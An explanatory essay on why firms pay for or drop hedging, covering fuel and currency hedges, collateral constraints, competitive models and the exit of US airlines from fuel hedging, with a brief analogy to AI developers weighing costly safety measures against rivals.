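# When Competition Makes Firms Abandon Costly Risk Reduction, and What It Implies for AI Developers

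## What hedging is and why firms pay for it

Hedging means making a contract or other arrangement that offsets a possible loss. A farmer can agree in spring on a price for the autumn harvest, and an exporter can fix today the rate at which it will exchange next year's foreign earnings. This protection costs something, and many firms go without it. Economists have asked whether firms stop paying for protection when their competitors don't pay, and the answers differ from one industry to another. The question also matters for companies that develop advanced AI, because making AI models safer takes money and time, and a developer that does this competes with developers that may not.

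### A fuel hedge in numbers

Suppose an airline expects to burn 100 million gallons of jet fuel next year, and fuel costs $2.50 a gallon today. The airline signs a contract with a bank that fixes its price at $2.50. It still buys fuel from its usual suppliers at the market price and settles the difference with the bank in cash. If fuel rises to $3.50, the airline pays its suppliers $350 million and receives $100 million from the bank. If fuel falls to $1.50, it pays its suppliers $150 million and the bank $100 million. Either way, the year's fuel costs it $250 million.

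Now suppose a rival of the same size is unhedged, meaning that it pays the market price for its fuel. Its bill is $350 million if fuel rises and $150 million if fuel falls. Fuel makes up 30% to 40% of airlines' costs, according to The Straits Times' *As Iran war drags on, airlines pull back on fuel hedges* (2026), so assume each airline spends another $500 million on everything else. The rival's total costs are then 13% above the hedged airline's when fuel rises and 13% below them when fuel falls. The hedged airline knows what its own fuel will cost, but not how that cost will compare with its rival's.

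Besides this possible loss against rivals, hedging has direct costs. An airline worried about rising fuel prices can buy an option, which gives it the right, but not the obligation, to buy fuel at a set price. If fuel gets cheaper, it lets the option lapse. The seller charges an upfront fee for this right, called the option premium. Southwest Airlines (2025) reported that its fuel cost $2.66 a gallon in 2024, including 7 cents of premiums and after subtracting 3 cents of payouts from the contracts. For 2025 it expected to pay $148 million in premiums on contracts covering at most 47% of its fuel, compared with net income of $465 million in 2024. Options, like fire insurance, can be worth buying even if they pay out little in a given year. But the premiums are an easy expense to cut, and Southwest ended the programme later in 2025.

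Firms may also have to post collateral, which is cash or other assets pledged to assure the other side of the contract that it will be paid. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein point out in *A Framework for Risk Management* that the amount of cash this ties up depends on the type of contract. With futures, which trade on an exchange, a firm must put up money every day to cover its losses so far. With a forward contract, which a dealer writes for one customer, the firm owes nothing until the end, but the dealer charges for the risk of waiting. As an example of collateral other than cash, Rampini, Sufi and Viswanathan (2014), in *Dynamic risk management*, cite a 2010 filing in which Southwest stated that it had pledged aircraft against its fuel hedges.

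Hedging also requires staff to forecast how much fuel the firm will need, choose the contracts and monitor them. For *The Theory and Practice of Corporate Risk Management*, Giambona, Graham and colleagues surveyed 1,161 risk managers around the world in early 2010. Of those who answered a question about derivatives (contracts whose value depends on a price, such as the price of oil or a currency), 64% were moderately or highly concerned about monitoring and evaluating the results.

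The total cost of hedging depends on the risk being hedged. In *Firms' Foreign Exchange Hedging*, Hommel and Piquard (2025) studied 1.5 million currency contracts of about 1,200 listed European firms. They estimated that fully hedging a large currency exposure costs roughly 0.1% to 1% of annual profits, which is unlikely to drive a firm out of a market.

### When hedging is worth nothing, and when it pays

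The usual starting point in finance is Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller's result from the 1950s. A company creates value by making good investments, and in a well-functioning capital market, how it finances them only affects how that value is divided among investors. By the same logic, hedging adds no value because it is also a financial transaction. A fairly priced hedge gains in some years, loses in others and breaks even on average. An investor who dislikes the oil risk in one company's shares can offset it by also holding shares in a company that benefits when oil prices move the other way. On this view, the fees and salaries a firm pays to hedge leave its owners slightly worse off.

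This benchmark shows what a reason to hedge must look like, though nobody takes it as a description of real firms. Stulz (2024), in *Risk, the Limits of Financial Risk Management, and Corporate Resilience*, writes the value of a firm as V = C(σ), where C is the cash the firm can expect on average and σ is the volatility of that cash. The benchmark holds if C is the same at every σ. Hedging creates value only if volatility lowers C.

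In an example from Stulz, a firm has a 20% chance of losing $10 million when a currency falls and a 20% chance of gaining $10 million when it rises. These cancel out on average, so a hedge is worth nothing. But suppose the loss would leave the firm too weak to fund a good project, and it would forgo another $5 million. No matching gain offsets this, so the risk now costs the firm $1 million on average (20% of $5 million), which shareholders cannot recover by trading on their own account. Economists call such an extra loss a deadweight cost.

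Three sources of deadweight cost come up most often. One is financial distress. Customers may avoid a manufacturer that might not survive to honour its warranties, so the risk of failure alone can reduce its sales. Another is taxes, which Smith and Stulz (1985) also considered in *The Determinants of Firms' Hedging Policies*. Suppose a firm pays 25% tax on profits and gets no refund for losses. If it is equally likely to earn $200 million or lose $100 million, it pays $25 million in tax on average. If a hedge fixes its profit at the average of $50 million, it pays $12.5 million. However, taxes do not seem to explain much of what firms do. Hankins and Hoberg report little evidence for this motive in their handbook chapter, *Risk Management*.

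The most influential explanation for hedging is that outside finance is expensive. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein formalized it in *Risk Management* (1992), which the *Journal of Finance* published in 1993. Investors cannot easily tell what a company is worth and suspect that it sells shares when they are overpriced, so its share price tends to fall by about 3% when it issues new ones. Lenders are wary of companies already deep in debt. Firms therefore rely on the cash they generate themselves and cut investment when that runs short, by about 35 cents for each dollar of lost cash flow in one study the paper cites.

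Their example for managers is a fictional drug company, Omega Drug, which wants to spend $200 million on research and will not raise outside funding. Its cash flow depends on the value of the dollar, and the three cases below are equally likely. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| The dollar | Cash before hedging | Research without a hedge | Payment from the hedge | Research with a hedge | Gain in value from hedging |
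|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 100 | 100 | +100 | 200 | +130 |
| Stays the same | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Falls | 300 | 200 | −100 | 200 | −100 |

When the dollar rises, the hedge pays for $100 million of research that Omega would otherwise have cancelled, and that research brings in future cash worth $130 million. Omega gives up $100 million when the dollar falls, but it had no better use for that money. The contract itself breaks even, but Omega comes out $10 million ahead on average because the hedge pays out when Omega is short of cash.

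The same reasoning gives firms good reason to hedge less. Froot and colleagues turn the company into Omega Oil, whose cash flow varies with the oil price in the same way. Drilling is less attractive when oil is cheap, so the company needs only $150 million in the bad case and $250 million in the good one. Because its need for cash already rises and falls with its cash flow, its best hedge is about half the size of Omega Drug's. A full hedge would leave it short of cash when drilling was most profitable. So a firm that leaves much of its risk unhedged may have had less need to hedge, rather than having given in to competition.

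Managers' own answers only partly fit the theory. Among the non-financial firms that Giambona and colleagues surveyed, two-thirds called better investment in difficult times an important reason to hedge, but 82% said the same of satisfying shareholders' expectations. Across the whole sample, 54% said their risk management did not improve their ability to fund attractive investments.

### Why small, weak firms hedge least

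Small and financially weak firms hedge the least, even though they should hedge the most if hedging protects firms from distress and expensive outside finance. Nance, Smith and Smithson (1993), in *On the Determinants of Corporate Hedging*, found that 104 of 169 firms used hedging instruments in 1986, and that the users were larger than the non-users. A later study of large US firms, cited by Rampini and colleagues, found that 17% of the smallest quarter used currency derivatives, compared with 75% of the largest quarter. In the 2010 survey, large non-financial firms were 25 percentage points more likely than small ones to have a risk management programme, after controlling for other differences.

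Part of the reason may be that a hedging programme has fixed costs, which a large firm spreads over more business. Rampini and colleagues point instead to collateral, which both lenders and the banks that sell hedges want. A firm with few assets has to choose between them, because whatever it pledges to secure a hedge cannot also secure a loan. When money is very tight, keeping the business running today is worth more to the firm than protection against next year's prices. A firm's financial weakness therefore makes a hedge both more valuable and harder to afford. Rampini and colleagues found this pattern in the fuel hedging of US airlines. The survey is consistent with it, since 59% of respondents said they would reduce or end their use of derivatives if they had to post more collateral.

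I would not stretch this to every kind of hedge.

Fewer than one in five of the currency contracts that Hommel and Piquard examined had collateral behind them, and firms with plenty of cash did not hedge less than others. But they studied only listed companies, which banks may trust more readily than small private businesses. The puzzle is also smaller when researchers count hedges other than derivatives. Hankins and Hoberg describe work showing that firms whose finances are worsening switch to purchase obligations, which are advance commitments to buy from a supplier. These tie up less collateral than derivatives.

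A firm near bankruptcy may instead choose not to hedge because it prefers to gamble at its lenders' expense. If prices move in its favor, its shareholders keep the gain, and if they don't, its lenders take much of the loss. Rampini and colleagues considered this possibility for airlines and judged collateral the more plausible cause.

### Four reasons to drop protection

A firm that stops paying for protection might do so for any of four reasons, and they can operate together.

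- Its rivals lack protection. If most airlines are unhedged, fares tend to move with fuel prices, and an unhedged airline recovers part of a fuel price rise from its passengers. A hedged airline risks having high costs when fuel and fares fall together. Here a firm gains more from protection when more of its rivals have it, which gives it an incentive to match them.
- Its rivals have protection. Froot and colleagues describe a camera maker that may build a plant in Germany. If its competitors are unhedged and the dollar falls, they cannot afford to build there, and the plant becomes more attractive to a company that has kept the money ready. If they are hedged, that advantage shrinks. Here a firm gains less from protection when more of its rivals have it, which gives it an incentive to differ from them.
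- Money is short. The firm faces a financial constraint: it lacks the cash, collateral or credit to pay for protection as well as its other needs.
- Others will bear the loss. Economists speak of external harm when a loss falls on people other than the firm that caused it. A firm that looks only to its own profit leaves such losses out of the calculation.

Another example from Stulz shows how much external harm can matter. A factory has a 5% chance of a fire, which would do $1 billion of damage without sprinklers and $100 million with them. Sprinklers cost $5 million and prevent $45 million of damage on average, for a net benefit of $40 million. Stulz assumes that the firm bears all the damage. If most of it instead falls on neighbours who cannot make the firm pay, sprinklers are worth buying for the firm only if it bears at least one-ninth of the damage, since one-ninth of $45 million is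 $5 million. Below that share, the firm saves money by leaving them out, even though it and its neighbours would together be $40 million better off with them. Both this problem and the shortage of money can arise even when a firm has no competitors. Competition can make either one worse, by reducing profits or by drawing customers to firms that skip the expense.

### The same question for AI developers

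Here, an AI developer is a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A safety measure is anything it does to lower the risk from its models that takes money, time or computing power, or reduces sales, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities or delaying its release until safeguards are ready. As with a hedge, the developer gives something up now to guard against a loss that may never come, and its rivals may choose not to, so each of the four reasons could apply. But a safety measure is more like the sprinklers than the fuel contract, because it is supposed to make the harm smaller or less likely, while a fuel hedge only moves the loss to a bank. It is also harder to value, because firms mostly use financial hedges for well-defined risks in the near future, and nobody can put a reliable probability on the worst harms from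 AI. Much of that harm could also fall on people who are neither the developer's shareholders nor its customers, in which case the developer, like the factory owner, may find that a measure that would benefit society overall isn't worth its own money.

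## How rivals' hedging changes the value of a firm's own hedge

When fuel prices rise, unhedged airlines can recover part of the added cost through higher fares, as long as most of their rivals are unhedged too. Economists call the share of a cost change that reaches customers' prices "pass-through". The higher the pass-through, the less a hedge steadies a firm's profit.

If rivals' hedging changes pass-through, it also changes how much a firm gains from hedging. Whether it changes pass-through depends on how hedged firms set output and prices, and economists disagree about that.

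### An example with three firms

*The Strategic Motives for Corporate Risk Management* (Nain, 2004) sets out the argument in a model of an industry with a limited number of competitors. A simple example has three firms making the same product, which sells for 100 minus the total number of units they produce. A unit costs either 28 or 52 to make, with equal chance, and all three firms face the same cost. Before the cost is known, a firm can hedge for free, which fixes its own cost at the average of 40. Once the cost is known, each firm chooses its output while taking the others' output as given (Cournot competition).

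Each extra unit earns the firm its margin (the price minus its unit cost) but lowers the price of everything else it sells by 1. The firm therefore earns the most when its output equals its margin, and its profit is then the margin squared.

When no firm hedges, all of them are exposed to the same change in cost. If the cost is 52, each firm makes 12 units, the price is 64, and each earns 144, a margin of 12 on 12 units. If the cost is 28, each makes 18 units, the price is 46, and each earns 324. The price moves by 18 when the cost moves by 24, so pass-through is 75%.

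Now suppose one firm hedges. Its cost stays at 40, but its rivals still produce less when their costs are high and more when they are low, so the price still moves between 49 and 61. The hedged firm earns 81 when its rivals' costs are low and 441 when they are high. Hedging has doubled the gap between its high and low profits, from 180 to 360.

| Rivals that hedge | The firm's own choice | Profit if the cost is 28 | Profit if the cost is 52 | Average profit |
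|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No hedge | 324 | 144 | 234 |
| None | Hedge | 81 | 441 | 261 |
| One | No hedge | 441 | 81 | 261 |
| One | Hedge | 144 | 324 | 234 |
| Both | No hedge | 576 | 36 | 306 |
| Both | Hedge | 225 | 225 | 225 |

When both rivals hedge, an unhedged firm faces much more risk. Its rivals no longer react to the cost, so the price moves only between 52 and 58, and the firm absorbs most of the change. It earns 576 if the cost is low and 36 if it is high. If it hedges too, the price stays at 55 and all three firms earn 225 whether the cost is low or high.

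In Nain's model, if m out of n firms hedge, an unhedged firm's margin moves by (m + 1)/(n + 1) of the change in cost, and a hedged firm's margin moves in the opposite direction by (n − m)/(n + 1). As more firms hedge, being unhedged becomes riskier and being hedged becomes safer.

### Steady profits or high average profits

A firm's profits are steadier when it makes the same hedging choice as its rivals, but higher on average when it makes the opposite choice. When neither rival hedges, the firm earns an average of 261 if it hedges and 234 if it doesn't. When both rivals hedge, it earns an average of 225 if it hedges and 306 if it doesn't.

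This happens because firms can adjust their output. The firm's margin averages 15 in every row of the table, but a lone hedger sells 21 units when its margin is 21 and only 9 when its margin is 9, so it sells more when it earns more on each unit. Average profit is 225 plus the square of how far the margin moves from 15. The margin moves by 3 for an unhedged firm with unhedged rivals, 6 for a lone hedger and 9 for a lone unhedged firm. In this model, anything that raises a firm's average profit also makes its profit less steady.

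If firms care only about average profit, one of the three will hedge. Each firm then earns 261, and would earn 234 if it alone switched, whether by dropping its hedge or by starting to hedge. In an industry of n firms, (n − 1)/2 will hedge, or five out of eleven. So competition in this model leaves some firms hedging and others not.

The result can change if low profits do extra damage, which is the main reason to hedge. Suppose a firm breaches the terms of its loans when its profit falls below 100, and the breach costs it another 200. If it is the only firm to hedge, it now earns 161 on average, because its profit falls to 81 half the time and triggers the breach. Staying unhedged like its rivals still earns it 234. If both rivals hedge, staying unhedged earns 206 and hedging earns 225. Each firm now does best by copying its rivals, so the industry can settle with every firm hedged or with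 none hedged. If the breach cost less than 54, one firm in three would hedge, as before.

Nain doubts that firms hedge only to copy their competitors. Hedging with derivatives must once have been rare in most industries, and imitation alone does not easily explain why any firm started.

Adam, Dasgupta and Titman (2007), in *Financial constraints, competition and hedging in industry equilibrium*, made the fullest case that firms will differ in whether they hedge. In their model, all firms start out identical, yet some hedge and others don't. The share that hedges depends on the number of firms, how strongly customers respond to prices, and how quickly production costs rise with output. Choices vary most in the most competitive industries. So if only some firms in a competitive industry hedge, it doesn't necessarily mean that the others are careless or that those hedging are about to stop.

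In that model, rivals affect each other partly through investment. *On the strategic value of risk management* (Léautier and Rochet, 2013) explains that how much a firm with limited access to finance can invest in the second period depends on how it hedged in the first. This resembles the camera maker's plant in Germany, which was worth more if competitors could not afford to build there. The paper also cites Loss (2012), which found that firms want to hedge more when one firm's investment makes its rivals' investments less worthwhile, and less when the investments reinforce each other.

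Mello and Ruckes, in a model from the same period, also studied firms that are short of finance and have some power over prices. These firms consider their rivals when choosing their hedging and output. Adam and Nain drew on both models in *Strategic Risk Management and Product Market Competition* to suggest that firms facing strong competition may leave their currency risk unhedged, hoping to gain an advantage over rivals if exchange rates move in their favor.

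Whether firms match their rivals or differ from them therefore depends on how much they dislike volatility, and the evidence on that is divided. In a 1998 survey of US companies that Adam and Nain cite, 40% said that higher profits, rather than lower volatility, best described the aim of their risk management. But *The Financial Engineering of Resilience* (Hommel and Piquard, June 2025 version) finds that European firms' need for cash does not fully explain how much they hedge. The model fitted the data only once Hommel and Piquard assumed that firms moderately dislike volatility for its own sake, perhaps because steady results are easier to explain to investors.

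### The problem with hedges settled in cash

The three-firm example assumes that a hedged firm acts as though making another unit costs it 40. That assumption fails for many common hedges, including a fuel contract that an airline settles with a bank in cash. The settlement depends on the fuel price and the quantity in the contract, not on how many flights the airline operates. The airline still pays the market price for the fuel an extra flight burns. A profit-maximizing airline should therefore choose its fares and flights as if it had no hedge.

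Suppose one firm in the example signs a cash-settled contract for 15 units, its average output without a hedge, at 40 each. If the cost is 52, the contract pays the firm 12 per unit, or 180. But another unit still costs 52 to make, so the firm makes 12 units, just as it would without the contract. It earns 144 from its business, or 324 including the contract. If the cost is 28, it earns 324 from its business and pays out 180, which leaves 144. The contract has swapped the firm's profits in the two cases. A contract for half the quantity would give the firm 234 in both.

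These figures are the same whether or not rivals have such contracts, because nobody's output changes. The firm no longer has a reason to match its rivals' hedging or to differ from it. It still has a reason to hedge only part of its costs, since prices already offset some of the change in costs.

Adam and Nain acknowledge this problem. If a firm has a contract to buy an input at a fixed price and the market price rises above it, the firm may do better to resell the input than to use it. If the contract covers less than the firm needs, it has to buy the rest at the market price. Either way, the market price determines what another unit costs. Adam and Nain point out that this makes it harder to find any effect of hedging on prices, and that researchers who do find one have to work harder to rule out other explanations.

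According to Léautier and Rochet, most theoretical work finds that hedging has no effect on how much firms produce or charge. They show that it can have an effect, provided that firms dislike risk, choose their output or prices before they know their costs, and commit publicly to their hedges. A firm that has promised to deliver goods at unknown cost takes on more risk with every unhedged unit. A hedge removes some of that risk, so the firm is willing to sell more.

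Rivalry can push hedging in either direction. When two firms compete by choosing quantities, each hedges more units than it expects to produce, because this commits it to a high output and makes its rival produce less. In one worked example, a firm that produces q units hedges q × (1 + 1/((3 + x)(1 + x))) units, where x is the firm's dislike of risk multiplied by the variance of its input cost, so the excess is always less than a third of output. When firms compete by choosing prices, each hedges less than it expects to sell, because leaving some units unhedged commits it to a higher price, which lets its rival charge more too.

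The timing condition fits car makers, an example Léautier and Rochet give, because they set prices or volumes for one or two quarters while the prices of steel and aluminium keep moving. It does not fit delivery companies such as FedEx and UPS, whose published surcharges follow the price of oil. Outside this model, a firm might also base its prices on locked-in costs because it cannot resell what it has bought, or because its managers price from average costs.

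The objection applies only to the effect of hedging on prices. A cash-settled hedge pays a firm when its unhedged rivals are short of cash, so rivals can still affect each other through investment.

### Currency hedging and American prices

If hedged firms ignored their hedges when setting prices, pass-through would be the same in industries that hedge a lot as in those that hedge little. Nain tested this with US data on currency hedging. A fall in the dollar makes imported parts and materials more expensive, which raises costs for many firms in an industry at once.

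Nain searched companies' 1999 annual reports for mentions of currency derivatives and collected less detailed data for 1997. Of 3,259 non-financial firms with some exposure to exchange rates, 548 used these derivatives. The price test covered 89 manufacturing industries each month from 1997 to 1999. It controlled for each industry's imports, exports, use of capital and concentration.

In an industry where no firm hedged, a 10% fall in the dollar was associated with a 1.8% rise in producer prices, relative to overall inflation, by the following month. The rise was 1.3% where a quarter of firms hedged and 0.9% where half did. Prices in the three-firm example behave similarly, with each additional hedger reducing the difference between the high and low price by 6. Adam and Nain later estimated that the same fall in the dollar raised prices by only about 0.8% in an industry without currency derivatives,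 and not at all in an industry with average use.

This is evidence that some firms base their prices on locked-in costs, but cause and effect could also run the other way. A firm that cannot raise its prices when the dollar falls, for example because its customers have long contracts, has more need of a hedge, so low pass-through would lead to hedging. Nain's comparison is vulnerable to this problem because it is largely between industries. Hedging data were also available for only two of the three years, and Nain assumed that firms that were hedged in 1999 had also been hedged in 1998. Adam and Nain used a method that allows prices and hedging to influence each other and still found the pattern. That makes reverse causation less likely, though such methods rely on their own assumptions.

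If hedging reduces pass-through, being unhedged should be riskier in industries where hedging is common. Nain tested this using share prices, because companies report profits too rarely. Among firms that probably relied on imports, a fall in the dollar hurt the shares of unhedged firms more when more of the industry hedged, and hurt the shares of hedged firms less.

Nain first identified likely importers as firms whose shares fell when the dollar did, which could have biased the result. A second sample, of all firms in the industries with the most imports relative to exports, showed the same pattern. Adam and Nain found that the pattern disappeared in highly competitive industries, where no firm has much influence over prices. This is the best evidence for the price mechanism, because if firms in an industry merely shared the same currency risk, there would be no obvious reason for the pattern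 to depend on their power over prices.

Hommel and Piquard's June 2025 version adds European evidence on rivals' currency exposure, which depends on where they produce and buy as well as on whether they hedge. Suppose a European manufacturer pays its workers in euros and sells in dollars. When the euro rises, the manufacturer needs to raise its dollar prices. It can do this without losing many customers if its competitors are under the same pressure, but not if their costs are in dollars.

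One study compared how strongly the prices of European exporters and exporters elsewhere respond to the euro–dollar rate in each manufacturing sector. The difference predicted how much currency risk firms in a sector faced and, less strongly, how much they hedged. This supports the idea that a firm's risk depends on its competitors, but it provides little evidence about whether firms copy their competitors' hedges.

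In the same data, half of the firms had negligible currency risk to begin with. For the most exposed tenth, exchange rates explained 28% of the variance in cash flow before hedging, and derivatives removed roughly half of that risk.

### Do firms follow their rivals?

Some firms watch their rivals' hedging. Nain cites Brown's 2001 case study of a large company that gathered information on its US competitors' currency hedging. Britain's energy regulator reported in 2008 that the six largest suppliers compared their hedges with one another's to keep their costs from diverging.

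Hedging also clusters by industry. Nain measured the share of each industry's market value that belonged to firms using currency derivatives. The share was below 10% in at least half of 234 industries and 60% or more in about a fifth. This pattern fits the all-or-nothing outcome in which firms copy each other, but it could also arise because firms in the same industry often buy from the same countries and sell to the same customers, and so need the same protection.

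To separate the two explanations, Nain looked for firms whose own need for a hedge had changed. She started with 1,292 firms that did not use currency derivatives in 1997 and reported no currency gains or losses that year, but had some exposure by 1999. She left out industries where hedging had grown by more than 10%, to exclude industry-wide shifts. By 1999, 104 of the firms had started to hedge. Firms were more likely to start if hedging was already common in their industry in 1997. Tax incentives, debt and research spending had no significant effect.

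The link was stronger in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales. In less concentrated industries it was weak or absent, depending on how Nain measured hedging. Nain argues that if firms were only following fashion or responding to a shared risk, concentration should not matter. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because firms with only a few large competitors can also watch them more closely, and their managers may find it more embarrassing to be the only one without a hedge when the currency moves.

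Nain also found that investors seemed to penalize firms for differing from their rivals. Nain measured firms' value by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. In industries where hedging was rare, hedged and unhedged firms had similar values. But an unhedged firm was worth 2.4% less than a hedged one in an industry at the 25th percentile of hedging, and 3.8% less at the median.

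Adam and Nain's later work undercuts this result. The low-valued firms that stayed unhedged while their competitors hedged had also had lower profit margins and share returns over the previous five years. The discount disappeared once Adam and Nain accounted for past performance. Weak firms were probably both less valuable and less likely to hedge. The revised finding fits the model of Adam, Dasgupta and Titman, in which firms adjust until hedged and unhedged firms are worth the same. It doesn't support the idea that a firm loses value by hedging differently from its competitors.

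Adam and Nain's other main result is that a smaller share of firms used currency derivatives in more competitive industries. This is closer to the claim that competition makes firms protect themselves less. They explain it by saying that these firms take a chance on exchange rates to get ahead. However, a correlation between industries cannot establish that motive. Small firms, for instance, hedge less for reasons unrelated to rivalry, and they may be more common in competitive industries.

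None of these studies observed a change in rivals' hedging caused by something outside the industry. Such a change would be the most direct test of whether one firm's hedge affects another's decision. For example, if a tax or regulation made hedging cheaper for some firms but not for their competitors, researchers could see whether the competitors hedged more, less or the same amount. Without such a test, the evidence that hedging affects prices and risk is stronger than the evidence that firms respond to their rivals' hedging.

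### When rivalry makes protection more valuable

A firm that runs short of cash may lose customers as well as the projects it cannot fund, because rivals pursuing the same opportunities can invest when it cannot. Economists call this predation risk. Strong competitors therefore give a firm a reason to hedge.

Haushalter, Klasa and Maxwell (2007), in *The influence of product market dynamics on a firm's cash holdings and hedging behavior*, found that firms used derivatives more and held more cash when their investment opportunities were more closely tied to those of their rivals. This was true both across industries and among firms in the same industry. They also found evidence in firms' investment that managing predation risk gave firms a strategic benefit when these ties were close.

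These results are also associations. Firms in fast-changing industries, for example, might both share opportunities with their rivals and have volatile income. Hankins and Hoberg cite the study as support for hedging against predatory rivals, but call for research that does more to establish cause. Still, the finding counts against a general rule that more rivalry means less protection. The effect of competition on hedging seems to depend partly on what a firm could lose when it is short of money, and a firm with close rivals can lose its place in the market.

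Stronger causal evidence comes from American life insurance, which has more than 1,000 firms and over $7 trillion in assets. In *Hedging and Competition*, Giambona, Kumar and Phillips studied state reforms that made hedging cheaper for insurers. States adopted the reforms at different times, which makes it easier to separate the reforms' effects from those of nationwide events. Insurers likely to find outside finance expensive hedged more after the reforms. They had lower risk and fewer negative income shocks. They also cut prices, sold more policies and gained market share.

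In this industry, then, hedging helped firms undercut their competitors. An insurer that is less likely to run into financial trouble can afford to charge less, so a hedge may be worth buying for the extra sales even if the contract itself only breaks even. The study examines how hedging affects competition, not whether competition makes firms hedge. But it shows that a firm under price pressure can have a reason to keep its hedge, provided the hedge costs less than the financial weakness it prevents.

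## US airlines stop hedging fuel: money, rivals and the 2026 price shock

Over roughly ten years, every large US airline that hedged its fuel stopped, the opposite of what the life insurers did. An airline might stop hedging because it is short of money or because its rivals have stopped. These reasons are easier to tell apart for airlines than for firms in most industries, because most US airlines disclose each year how much of the next year's fuel they have hedged.

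### How debt and hedges compete for collateral

An airline that fixes the price of 100 million gallons of fuel at $2.50 a gallon will owe the bank $100 million if the price falls to $1.50. The bank may therefore ask for aircraft of that value as security. But airlines also borrow against their aircraft, and the same aircraft cannot fully secure both debts.

Suppose the airline has $300 million of aircraft to pledge, and the hedge would tie up $100 million of that as collateral. If the airline needs to borrow only $150 million, it has enough left over for the hedge. If it needs to borrow the full $300 million to keep flying, hedging means borrowing $100 million less and cancelling flights.

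Suppose spending $100 million on those flights would return $130 million, a gain of $30 million. The hedge itself breaks even on average, but when fuel is expensive, its $100 million payout also saves the airline $40 million in other losses. If fuel prices are equally likely to rise or fall, hedging is therefore worth $20 million on average. The stronger airline hedges and is better off by that amount. The weaker one would gain $20 million from hedging but lose the $30 million gain from the flights, so it stays unhedged, even though expensive fuel would hurt it at least as much as the stronger airline.

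Rampini and colleagues built their model on this trade-off. The earlier theory of Froot and colleagues assumes that a hedge needs no collateral and that the firm has nothing else to invest in when it signs the contract, so a firm short of money hedges more. In the newer model, a firm stops hedging if its net worth (its assets minus its debts) is low enough.

An airline can avoid posting collateral by buying options, since an option's buyer never owes more than the premium. But the airline must pay the premium up front, out of the same scarce cash.

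### What airlines did when money ran out

Rampini and colleagues tested the model on the annual filings of 23 US airlines from 1996 to 2009, with 270 observations that each covered one airline in one year. In 30% of these, the airline had no hedge. Excluding regional carriers whose larger partners supplied their fuel, the average hedge covered only 20% of the next year's expected fuel costs.

Airlines with higher net worth, more cash flow and better credit ratings hedged more. The same airline also hedged more after its net worth rose and less after it fell. Earlier researchers had suggested that small airlines lacked the resources or foresight to hedge. Better finance departments at large, successful airlines might explain the differences between airlines, but they probably don't explain the changes within one, because an airline's expertise is unlikely to change that much from one year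 to the next.

The clearest evidence comes from ten cases of financial distress, in which an airline's credit rating fell to CCC+ or lower, or an unrated airline went bankrupt. These airlines hedged about 30% of their expected fuel costs two years before distress, about 25% one year before, and less than 5% in the year distress began. Two years later, they hedged almost 20%. Two years before distress, none of them said that collateral or weak finances limited their hedging, but 70% did in the year it began.

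Competition from rivals is unlikely to explain this pattern, because hedging dropped when the airline itself got into trouble. The link between net worth and hedging also held whether oil prices were rising or falling, and it held with Southwest, the best-known hedger, excluded. But there are only ten cases, and if several came from the same bad years for the industry, they are not ten independent tests.

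As Delta's cash ran down, its lenders and hedging partners both wanted collateral, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why a troubled airline would abandon fuel hedging* (2014). Delta cut its hedges from 65% of expected fuel costs in fiscal 2003 to 8% in fiscal 2004. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2005, blaming its debt and high fuel prices.

### Why collateral matters less for currency hedges

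Collateral explains much less about how European companies hedge currencies, since fewer than one in five of the contracts that Hommel and Piquard studied were backed by it. Firms negotiate the terms privately with a bank, which can waive collateral if it trusts them, and they almost never use futures, which require cash deposits.

Hommel and Piquard estimate that access to currency derivatives raises a firm's value by 1.0%. Steadier dividends contribute 0.6 percentage points of this and better cash management only 0.1. In their model, firms don't hedge everything because changing a hedge has internal costs, such as those created by company rules that fix the share of exposure to hedge.

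The two studies conflict less than they seem to. About 45% of the currency contracts by value expired within three months, which limits how much a bank can lose. The firms using them were listed companies, most of them presumably far from bankruptcy. The airlines that stopped hedging in the older study were close to failure, and fuel made up about a fifth of the industry's costs. A bank that trusts a healthy exporter for three months may still demand collateral from an airline rated CCC+. A shortage of collateral is therefore a good explanation when a failing firm drops its hedges, but a poor one when a healthy firm does.

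### The airlines leave one by one

American, United and Delta stopped hedging fuel about ten years ago, according to Sherwood News' *Southwest stopped fuel hedging a year ago. Whoops*. JetBlue followed in 2021. Alaska stopped buying new contracts in late 2023 and announced this in February 2024. Southwest, the last major US airline with a hedging programme, ended it in 2025.

A shortage of money does not explain the last two exits well, because Southwest was profitable and Alaska had been buying options, which tie up no collateral. Nor does it explain why Delta still does not hedge. Delta Air Lines (2026) reported in April that all three rating agencies rated its debt investment grade and that it had substantial unpledged assets. Delta has gone without hedging for about a decade, with much stronger finances than the distressed airlines of the earlier period, which resumed much of their hedging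 within two years.

Alaska and Southwest both gave cost as a reason to stop hedging. Bloomberg's *Alaska Air Halts Oil Hedging Program, Leaving Few US Holdouts* (2024) quotes Alaska's finance chief, Shane Tackett, as saying the company had started to rethink the purpose of hedging oil. His main complaint was about refining margins (the gap between the prices of crude oil and the fuel refined from it), which Alaska's crude-only options did not cover.

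Suppose crude costs $2.00 a gallon and the refining margin adds 50 cents. If refinery breakdowns push the margin to $1.00, jet fuel rises from $2.50 to $3.00, but an option on crude pays nothing because the price of crude hasn't changed. Tackett said refinery outages on the West Coast, where Alaska is based, had made margins there particularly volatile. Southwest called hedging expensive and unreliable, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *U.S. airlines no longer hedge fuel costs*. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said refining margins are very hard to hedge.

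Past hedging losses probably mattered too. Several US carriers had used swaps, which fix a price in both directions, and lost heavily when fuel got cheaper. During the pandemic, airlines lost billions of dollars on hedges. A swap is supposed to lose money when fuel is cheap, so such a loss does not show that hedging was a mistake. But the airline has to pay it while its unhedged rivals have lower costs, and its managers have to explain it to shareholders.

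Hedging had worked better for Southwest, saving it $1.3 billion in 2008 and $1.2 billion in 2022. The 2022 saving alone would pay for about eight years of premiums at the rate Southwest planned for 2025. Its managers may have doubted that such a year would come again soon, or cared more about the certain expense than the possible savings.

Airlines may also have counted on raising fares instead of hedging. In March 2026 Ravi Shanker, a Morgan Stanley analyst, expected US airlines to stay unhedged and pass lasting fuel price increases on to passengers. An airline can raise fares more easily when its rivals are unhedged too, so each airline that stopped hedging may have made it a little safer for the next one to stop.

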